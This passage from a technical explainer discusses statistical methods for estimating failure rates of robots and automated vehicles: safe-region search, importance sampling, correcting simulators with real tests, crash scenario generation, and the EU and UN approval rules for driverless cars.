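The two policies need very different numbers of runs to arrive at the same safe region. Starting from a lean of 9 degrees, random pushes make the robot fall only about once in 6,000 runs, while the harsher policy nearly always makes it fall. A tester who uses random pushes and stops after 2,302 runs without a fall could easily accept 9 degrees as safe. The theorem guarantees agreement only in the limit, and a policy that rarely takes critical actions approaches that limit slowly, just as Monte Carlo testing is slow to find rare failures.

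The condition resembles the one for importance sampling, where the proposal must be able to produce every failure that could occur in use. But importance sampling can also include scenarios that never occur in use, because their weight is zero. The safe-region method has no such correction, so if the robot falls after a single push stronger than any in real use, the algorithm removes a state that may be safe.

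The tester therefore has to decide which actions are possible. In the original walking-robot example, the pushes have a normal distribution, which has no maximum, so a fall is possible from every state and the safe region is empty. Weng and colleagues had the same problem in a simulation of a car between two others. If the car behind could accelerate while the one in front braked, the two could always cause a crash, so the researchers did not let the car behind accelerate. Such limits make the test depend on probability again, because a tester would normally exclude an action for being too unlikely.

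Policies that cannot take the same actions may find quite different regions. For example, the cut-in and trained opponents described earlier each exposed unsafe states that the other missed.

### The two-robot experiment

Weng and colleagues tested the theorem on two simulated disc-shaped robots, each with a radius of half a metre, moving on a flat surface. The six numbers in the state were the distance between the robots in each of two directions, up to 10 metres, and each robot's velocity in those directions, up to 1 metre per second.

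The tested robot headed for a random target and avoided collisions with a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that limits the robot's acceleration so that it stays in a safe region. The other robot did the same under the nominal policy. Under the harsher policy, it tried to intercept the tested robot by predicting its path, but still obeyed the same collision-avoidance limits. The researchers used these shared limits to satisfy the theorem's condition, and the limits made the harsher policy much less aggressive than an opponent that would do anything to cause a crash.

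In theory, the control barrier function prevents all collisions from within its safe region, assuming continuous control. The simulated robots updated their actions ten times a second. In the test, robots heading towards each other needed more distance than the theory predicted.

The regions found with the two policies shrank as ε decreased. The harsher policy gave a smaller region for the same ε, but at ε = 0.001 the two were almost the same size. This supports the theorem, although two regions of equal size can still contain different states.

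The researchers then converted the region into a failure rate by subtracting its share of all non-collision states from one. This gave a rate of 0.01078 from an average of 5,250 runs, compared with a Monte Carlo collision rate of 0.01089 from 50,000 runs.

The standard error of the Monte Carlo rate is √(0.01089 × 0.98911 / 50,000), or about 0.0005. The two results differ by 0.00011, about a quarter of that, so they are consistent. However, the Monte Carlo test could not have detected a disagreement much smaller than 10%. The region has a similar uncertainty, since ε = 0.001 allows an error of about 9% of the reported rate. Neither method was precise enough to explain a match to within 1%, so the match is partly luck.

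The cells were also large compared with the unsafe area. A rate of 0.01078 corresponds to an average of 4.3 square metres of unsafe positions around the tested robot, excluding those where the robots already overlap. A ring with this area around the robot would be about half a metre wide, while the smallest cells were 1 metre across.

Weng and colleagues point out that the Monte Carlo estimate used nearly ten times as many runs as a single search for the region. But the region's size was an average over repeated searches, apparently 20, which would total about 105,000 runs. A fairer comparison would use the error of a single search. With the same 5,250 runs, Monte Carlo testing would have had a relative standard error of 13%.

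### From a safe region to a failure rate

The conversion that Weng and colleagues used is:

μ = 1 − (size of the safe region) / (size of the whole non-failure region)

To see when this is correct, split the failure rate according to where a run starts:

μ = P(start outside Φ) × P(failure | start outside Φ) + P(start inside Φ) × P(failure | start inside Φ)

The last term is small if the region really is safe. The two formulas then agree if starting states are evenly distributed and nearly every run that starts outside the region fails.

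If the distribution is uneven, the formula can be very inaccurate. For the walking robot, with push strength as the state and a range from −6 to 6, it again gives 37.5% instead of 0.026%.

Even when states are evenly distributed, the failure rate depends on the range they cover. In the two-robot experiment, the researchers left out distances above 10 metres because they did not matter for safety. If they had allowed up to 20 metres in each direction and found the same unsafe area, the rate would have dropped from 1.08% to 0.27%. A Monte Carlo test with evenly distributed starting states would have shown much the same drop, so the two methods could have agreed on either number.

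The leaning example does not meet the other requirement, that failure be nearly certain outside the safe region. Suppose the robot's starting lean is evenly distributed between −20 and 20 degrees. The safe region covers 40% of this range, so the formula gives a failure rate of 60%. Under the harsher policy, the robot does fall in almost 60% of runs. Random pushes give the same safe region, but the robot often recovers from leans between 8 and 16 degrees and falls in only 40% of runs.

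This must be possible if the researchers' other claims are right. If a region's size always determined the failure rate, every policy that satisfied the consensus theorem would give the same rate. Weng and colleagues rightly say that different testing policies do not generally give the same rate.

The formula works better when the same starting state nearly always leads to the same outcome. The results for the five opponents on the simulated three-lane road appear to confirm this, though they are not strong independent evidence. One can calculate each safe region's size from the overlaps between regions that Weng and colleagues published. For the car that could change lanes, the formula then matches all five reported collision rates to a tenth of a percentage point. Random sampling should have produced differences of around one percentage point in the larger rates, so the starting states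 may have been evenly spaced instead, or the two sets of figures may share data.

### What a region adds to a failure rate

Weng and colleagues tested legged robots and mapped the changes of speed that each could make without falling. These safe regions were similar in size for the two-legged robot Cassie and the humanoid Digit when both used controllers based on physical models. But the robots' abilities to speed up and slow down abruptly were opposite, which comparing only the sizes of the regions would not have shown.

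In another test, similar to the walking-robot example, Cassie received repeated pushes while walking at a steady speed. It was more stable against pushes from the left at 0.2 metres per second and from the right at 0.4 metres per second. The researchers found that, even without pushes, the robot drifted to the left at the lower speed and to the right at the higher one, by less than 5 centimetres in 10 seconds, which may explain the difference.

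Safe regions can also show when one system is better throughout the tested range. On slopes, Digit's learned controller was safe wherever its model-based controller was safe, and in some other states. In a driving simulator, Weng and colleagues found the same relationship between a cautious driving program and an aggressive one. If one region contains the other and failure is nearly certain outside each region, the ranking does not depend on how likely each starting state is.

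Often neither safe region contains the other. In the three-car simulation, Weng and colleagues compared a middle car that always braked as hard as it could with one that followed a standard driving model. The hard-braking car's safe region was about 9% larger with respect to the car in front, but 15% smaller with respect to the car behind. In total, the standard model's safe region was 4% larger. They caution that a larger region does not necessarily make a driving policy safer.

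The tests on legged robots were also repeatable. The researchers mapped each robot's safe speed changes five times with different random seeds, at a confidence level of 99.9%. For each of the six combinations of robot and controller, the five regions were identical. At 99%, the lowest overlap was 90%. The cells were 0.4 metres per second wide in each direction, so they hid small differences, as a coarse grid does for failure rates.

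### The cost of more variables

A full search for Digit took an average of 619 runs of up to 10 seconds each, or less than two hours of simulated time. More than half of them, 342, were the failure-free runs required at the end. The tests were this short partly because they used only two or three variables and allowed ε to be 0.02. With that ε, a robot that falls in one run out of 50 could pass, though few people would consider it safe.

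The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem Monte Carlo testing does not have. Covering the six-variable space of the two-robot experiment with cells of the final size would take 250,000 cells. A third robot would add four variables and raise the number to 2.5 billion.

The number of runs needed for the final check also doesn't depend on the number of variables, since 2,302 clean runs are enough for any region. Finding a region that passes takes most of the work. But the check gives little information about individual cells. With 250,000 cells and ε = 0.001, as many as 250 could be unsafe.

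*Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes the safe region with a formula instead of cells. A state counts as safe if a function with adjustable coefficients is zero or positive there. An optimiser uses sampled states to find coefficients that satisfy the safety conditions, then tries to make the region as large as possible. This reduces the problem to choosing coefficients, but limits the region to shapes that the formula can represent.

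### Whether harsher policies save runs

Weng and colleagues claimed in the two-robot paper that a more dangerous policy needs fewer runs if it satisfies the consensus condition. Their later impossibility theorem seems to contradict this, since it implies that no order of testing is better than any other when averaged over all conceivable systems.

Both claims can be true because the first is about one particular system. A policy that takes that system's critical actions more often will remove unsafe states sooner, but the tester has to guess which actions are critical.

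When one car follows another in the same lane, hard braking by the front car is an obvious guess for the worst case. In one such test, Weng and colleagues found that choosing the front car's acceleration at random took five times as many runs as always braking at the limit.

Even a perfect guess has a limited benefit, because a harsher policy can shorten only the search that comes before the final clean runs, which every policy requires. In the two-robot experiment, those clean runs made up at least 2,302 of the 5,250 runs.

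### Certifying a candidate region

Engineers sometimes already have a candidate safe region, calculated from a simplified model. In April 2026, Dietrich and colleagues proposed a way to test such a candidate in a more realistic simulation. They call a safe region a viable initial set, meaning a set of starting conditions from which the system meets its requirements. The system may leave the set afterwards, so a requirement could be, for example, to reach a target without hitting anything.

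The method estimates how often runs starting in the candidate region fail, weighted by the nominal distribution p. It first uses a Gaussian process to learn which part of the region is prone to failure. It then draws a share α of the starting states from that part and the rest from p, and corrects the results with importance weights. No weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α).

With probability at least 1 − β, the failure rate μ inside the region satisfies:

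μ ≤ μ̂ + √[2V ln(2/β) / n] + 7W ln(2/β) / [3(n − 1)]

Here μ̂ is the weighted estimate and V is the variance of the weighted results. The last term allows for failures that the test has not yet found. In the earlier example with 450 pushes, a tenth of them from p, the test usually missed every fall from the right and reported a small standard error. This formula would give an upper bound of about 19% at 95% confidence, which is valid but far too high to be useful.

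The last term also limits how low a failure rate the method can certify. With α = 0.15 and 95% confidence, the bound cannot be lower than about 10/n, while n Monte Carlo runs without a failure support a bound of 3/n. The method is therefore more useful for measuring a moderate failure rate precisely than for showing that a rate is very low.

Dietrich and colleagues tested it on the braking car described earlier. They calculated the candidate region assuming the car could brake at 8 m/s², then simulated a car that could manage only 3 m/s². About 0.845% of the starting states in the region led to a collision, nearly all of them close to its edge. The bound from importance sampling approached this rate faster than the one from ordinary Monte Carlo testing.

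Another test used a simulated drone with 12 state variables, which had to stay within a set range of heights. After a million runs, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 0.0138 and Monte Carlo testing gave 0.0143. The true rate was about 0.0137. The learned region missed some of the failures, but the importance sampling bound still held because the method also drew starting states from the distribution p.

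This is a safer way to get from a region to a failure rate. The overall rate is at most the probability of starting outside the region plus the bound on the failure probability for runs that start inside it. This holds whether or not runs that start outside fail, but the tester again needs to know p.

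## Whether an agreed number matches the road

Every estimate of the failure rate so far, except those from road testing, depends on the nominal distribution p, and nearly all also depend on a simulator. If Monte Carlo testing and importance sampling use the same wrong p or the same inaccurate simulator, they will agree on a wrong number.

Suppose the pushes that the walking robot receives in real use have a standard deviation of 1.1, while both testers assume 1. Both tests then give a failure rate of about 0.000264. With Z as a standard normal variable, the true rate is:

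μ = P(Z > 4/1.1) + P(Z < −3.5/1.1) = 0.000138 + 0.000732 ≈ 0.00087

That is 3.3 times what both testers report.

Errors in the simulator work the same way. If p is right but the real robot's limits are 5% closer to zero than the simulated ones, at 3.8 and −3.325, the true failure rate is about 0.00051, almost twice the agreed number.

### Why errors in the tail matter most

The two distributions differ little for most pushes. About 95% of pushes are between −2 and 2 if the standard deviation is 1, and 93% if it is 1.1. But the wider distribution has 2.6 times the density at −3.5 and 8 times the density at 5, so the error in the failure rate grows as the system gets safer. For the improved robot, which falls above 5 or below −4.5, the true rate would be 6.6 times the reported one, compared with 3.3 times before the improvement.

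Recordings of ordinary use provide little information about these rare pushes. Suppose a tester records 1,000 real pushes, finds a standard deviation of exactly 1, and already knows that the distribution is normal. The 95% range for the true standard deviation still extends about 4% either side of 1, which allows failure rates from 0.00014 to 0.00046. A standard error calculated from the test runs does not include this uncertainty.

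In practice, the tester doesn't know the shape of the distribution either. For example, one push in 1,000 might be a hard shove of strength 5, equally likely to come from either side, while the rest follow the assumed distribution. The failure rate would then rise to about 0.0013, nearly five times the assumed rate, but the standard deviation would rise only to 1.012. A sample of 1,000 recorded pushes would have a 37% chance of containing no hard shoves.

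A tester who makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of pushes has to count how often real pushes exceed the robot's limits. Estimating that frequency with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 378,000 recorded pushes, the same as the number of Monte Carlo runs. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs but not the number of recordings.

As a precaution, testers can choose a pessimistic p, as Warner and colleagues did with their sensor noise, so that the result is more likely to be too high than too low. They can also save the scenarios and outcomes from an importance sampling test. If they later get better data on real pushes, they can recalculate the weights with the new p without running the robot again, as long as the old proposal covered the relevant failures well.

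### Checking simulated traffic against recorded crashes

Traffic models fitted to recorded driving can also misestimate the rate of rare events. The Michigan model by Feng and colleagues covers only dry roads in daylight, so its crash rate doesn't apply to rain or darkness. Its drivers also act independently, so it may understate how often two make a mistake at the same moment, such as when low sun dazzles both.

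Larger datasets do not necessarily help, because companies collect most of them during uneventful driving. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead used surveillance footage of accidents. From about 1,000 videos, they kept 144 scenarios, extracted the paths of 385 road users, and labelled each user as an aggressor, recipient or bystander. They trained a model on these paths to recognise dangerous driving, so that a scenario generator could choose attacks resembling real ones.

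Driving programs trained against these attacks succeeded 9.2% more often on average. This is evidence the scenarios are useful for training, but it doesn't show that they occur in realistic proportions. The researchers had removed unavoidable collisions and videos their software could not process well, so even the 144 scenarios are not a random sample of crashes.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes CrashSim, a generator that comes closer to checking proportions. CrashSim starts from recorded city traffic, and an AI model that interprets images and text picks out an interaction that could turn into a crash. CrashSim then looks up a similar real crash and uses it to guide a diffusion model, which generates the vehicles' movements.

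The researchers sorted the generated crashes into five categories, such as lane-change conflicts and conflicts between vehicles following each other, and compared the shares with those of real crashes. They used the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of category i among generated and real crashes. CrashSim's distance was 0.093, so moving 9.3% of the generated crashes into other categories would make the shares match. Without the model that interprets the scene, it was 0.281. The program produced too many lane-change crashes because the city recordings contained many cars in adjacent lanes.

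Peng and colleagues also compared what happened before impact. Emergency responses, such as hard braking, made up 22% of the generated crash sequences and 32% of the real ones. Without the library of real crashes, the generated share dropped to 12%. Simulated drivers therefore still react less than real drivers.

The crash types match partly because the program receives statistics on real crash types as guidance. The match also doesn't test the crash rate. The walking robot shows that a realistic mix of failures reveals little about how often they happen. Pushes from the right cause 88% of falls with a standard deviation of 1 and 84% with 1.1. The total variation distance between the two mixes is 0.04, less than half of CrashSim's, but the failure rates differ by a factor of 3.3.

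CrashSim's scenarios are more useful for comparing driving planners. On a normalised scale, the gap between the best and worst of five planners was 0.08 in the original recordings and 0.58 in the generated scenarios. The generated scenarios can show which planner copes better with this set of dangerous situations, but not how often any of them would crash in use.

### Correcting simulated results with a few real tests

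Real tests can correct a simulator's errors without replacing it. The tester runs n scenarios both in reality and in simulation, and another k scenarios only in simulation. The method of control variates combines the results:

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ

Here Fᵢ is the real result in scenario i, Gᵢ is the simulated result in the same scenario, and G′ⱼ is the result of an extra simulated run. The coefficient β sets how much the estimate relies on the simulator. If β is 1, the estimate is the simulated average plus the average difference between the real and simulated results. If β is 0, it is the average of the real results.

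With a fixed β, the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the simulator is, provided that all the scenarios come from p. A better simulator makes the estimate more precise. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best choice of β:

Var(μ̂) = [1 − ρ²k/(k + n)] × Var(F)/n

The correlation ρ measures how well the simulated results track the real ones. At a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited simulation reduces the variance by only a quarter.

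Luo and colleagues tried the method on an automated car at intersections, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. They measured the car's closest distance to another vehicle in 138 real drives, the matching simulations and 781 extra simulations. The real and matching simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995. The method cut the variance of the estimated average by 83%, so an ordinary average would have needed 807 real drives to be as precise.

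The method helped much less with a four-legged robot. The researchers measured how far its speed strayed from the commanded speed in 200 real trials. These errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the simulated ones, so the simulations barely reduced the estimate's variance. Training a model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command raised the correlation to about 0.6, but the variance still fell by only 6%. Luo and colleagues say that this reduction would otherwise have required 38% more real tests. But the variance of an ordinary average is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so about 6% more would have been enough.

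A related method, prediction-powered inference, uses the formula with β = 1 and adds a confidence interval that is valid for small samples. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied it to a robot arm in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). The arm had learned to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, and they tested how well it handled other objects, scoring each attempt from 0 to 1. With 60 objects tested in both reality and simulation, and 700 more in simulation only, the average confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. They estimated that this saved more than 25% of the real tests. In another experiment, where the correlation was −0.05, simulation gave no benefit.

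They also warn that the usual intervals for control variates can be too narrow. These intervals depend on a variance estimated from the paired tests, and that estimate may be too low when there are few pairs.

Neither method can correct a wrong scenario distribution p. The extra simulated objects for the robot arm came from a different collection than the real ones, because no large set of real objects with matching computer models existed. If the simulated objects were easier to grasp on average, the estimate would be biased even if the simulator copied the real robot perfectly. Luo and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in driving data, which companies tend to collect in interesting or dangerous situations.

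### Why rare failures are harder to correct

These experiments measured averages of common quantities. When failures are rare, most paired tests end without a failure in both reality and simulation. For the walking robot whose real limits are 5% closer to zero than the simulated ones, the real and simulated outcomes differ only for pushes between the two sets of limits, about one push in 4,000. In 78% of tests with 1,000 paired pushes, no outcomes would differ, and with β = 1 the corrected estimate would then stay at the simulator's 0.000264.

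With unlimited simulation, estimating the true failure rate of 0.00051 with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 95,000 real pushes instead of 194,000, but few testers could run even 95,000.

The tester would need far fewer real pushes by choosing hard ones and reweighting the results. With pushes drawn from the equal mixture of normals centred on 4 and −3.5, about 620 would be enough if the estimate used no simulated results, and about 490 if it did. Most of the saving comes from knowing where to push. The tester can learn this from simulation even when the simulated failure rate is wrong, but the weights still require the correct p. More than half of these pushes would make the real robot fall, which could damage it.

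*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses control variates to decide where to test. For each candidate scenario, the method combines results from a stand-in system that takes fewer resources to run with predictions about the target system in nearby scenarios. It is designed to find scenarios in which the target fails, so its results would need importance weights to give a failure rate.

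### Comparing simulated rates with road rates

The most direct check is to compare a simulated failure rate with one measured on the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an example with made-up numbers. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones, or 2.25%. The probability that the simulator is accurate enough is then about 0.83, below the required 0.95.

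The simulated rate is a third lower than the road rate, but the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, so the tester can't tell whether the simulator is wrong or the road sample was unlucky. It is much harder to tell these apart when failures are rare. If real pushes had a standard deviation of 1.1, the walking robot would fall an average of only 0.4 times in 500 pushes, and most tests would show no falls.

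In the 2025 humanoid tests by Weng and colleagues, the tracking error was about 0.47 in simulation and 0.39 on the real robot. The gap is about as large as the error bound for a single result, so it might come from the tests themselves. But the agreement among the simulated tests was not evidence that the real robot would get the same score.

Over OpenPilot's 10 million road miles, the simulated failure rate from Norden and colleagues would mean about 8,000 moments within a tenth of a second of a collision. This is hard to check against road records because OpenPilot assists a human driver, who can brake first, and because most of the real cars had radar, unlike the simulated one.

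Driverless cars avoid the first of these problems. Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes are enough to show that a simulated injury rate is 3.3 times too low, but its three serious crashes are too few to reveal the same error in a simulated rate of serious crashes. A simulator with that error would predict about 0.9 serious crashes over the same distance, and a count of three would still be plausible. Road data can therefore validate a simulator's predictions of common outcomes first, while its predictions of the worst outcomes remain uncertain.

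### What the EU requires for approval

Regulators have to decide whether to approve a vehicle before it has driven much on public roads. In the EU, fully automated vehicles need approval under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The assessment combines a set of traffic scenarios, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests of the most relevant scenarios, a check on the credibility of any simulation tools, and reporting once the vehicles are in use.

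Under the regulation, manufacturers choose their own acceptance criteria rather than having to meet a single failure rate set for every vehicle. They take into account accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the technology. A footnote suggests a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the vehicle is no riskier than similar manually driven transport.

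By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating that target at 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is about 750 million miles, two and a half times Waymo's total mileage. A manufacturer seeking its first approval could support such a claim only indirectly, for example with simulations, whose results depend on p.

The regulation is stricter about individual scenarios. The vehicle must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, if nobody has cut in between them. It must also avoid a vehicle that cuts in, provided that the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand and the time-to-collision at the cut-in is above:

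v/(2b) + r + t/2

Here v is the difference in speed and b is the vehicle's maximum braking, which the regulation takes to be 6 m/s² for most vehicles. The other two terms allow r = 0.1 seconds to start braking and t = 0.3 seconds to reach full force. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds. If passengers are standing or not wearing seat belts, the regulation assumes gentler braking, and the threshold rises to 3.63 seconds.

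These requirements amount to a worst-case test with limits that exclude many crashes no driver could have avoided. The regulation also directs manufacturers to consider critical situations that are not already in their databases. This is a sensible response to the lack of data on rare events, but the regulation does not specify what probability to assign to those situations.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires a car using automated valet parking to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, at a maximum speed of 30 km/h. Approval authorities set the pass and fail criteria, and one of the listed tests places a small object behind a curve on a ramp. The European Commission adopted these requirements to prepare for lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type, starting with valet parking.

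With the braking figures above, a car at 30 km/h needs about 8 metres to stop, so it could not brake in time for a child who ran out 3 metres ahead. Manufacturers can reduce this risk by lowering the car's maximum speed, but passing the listed tests would still show only that the car handled those cases.

### What the UN rules add

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and real-world trials to demonstrate its safety. They must also keep monitoring and reporting its performance after approval.

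These rules are built around a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft did not prescribe a single performance metric. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

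The comparison with a competent human could therefore mean showing that a manufacturer's cars crash less often than human drivers do, or that they avoid every crash a competent driver would have avoided. Cars could meet the first standard and fail the second, for example if they prevented thousands of rear-end collisions but sometimes hit a pedestrian whom any attentive driver would have seen.

One of the new rules, UN Regulation No. 185, also requires evidence of coverage, meaning how fully the tests represent the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. Manufacturers must explain their metrics and targets, and assessors judge the combined coverage of virtual, track and road tests. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes the relevant paragraphs in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* and says the regulation takes effect in January 2027.

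Coverage measures how much of the input range has been tested, which is different from a failure rate or a worst-case pass. A tester could reach complete coverage by this measure by dividing the walking robot's pushes from −6 to 6 into 12 equal intervals and testing each one. The tests would include both failure modes, but the results would not show that pushes beyond 5 are thousands of times rarer than pushes beyond 2.

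Monitoring after approval can reveal such an error in p, and does so faster if it records more than failures. Suppose the walking robot receives 10,000 pushes in service. The testers expect 2.6 falls, but if the real standard deviation is 1.1, the average is 8.7. Seven or more falls would be a strong warning, and in that case there is about a 76% chance of seeing that many. Counting all pushes stronger than 3 from either side gives a much clearer signal, because the testers would see about 64 instead of the 27 they expect. Similarly, monitoring for a car would record hard braking and close cut-ins as well as crashes. The EU regulation already requires vehicles to record when an emergency manoeuvre begins and ends.
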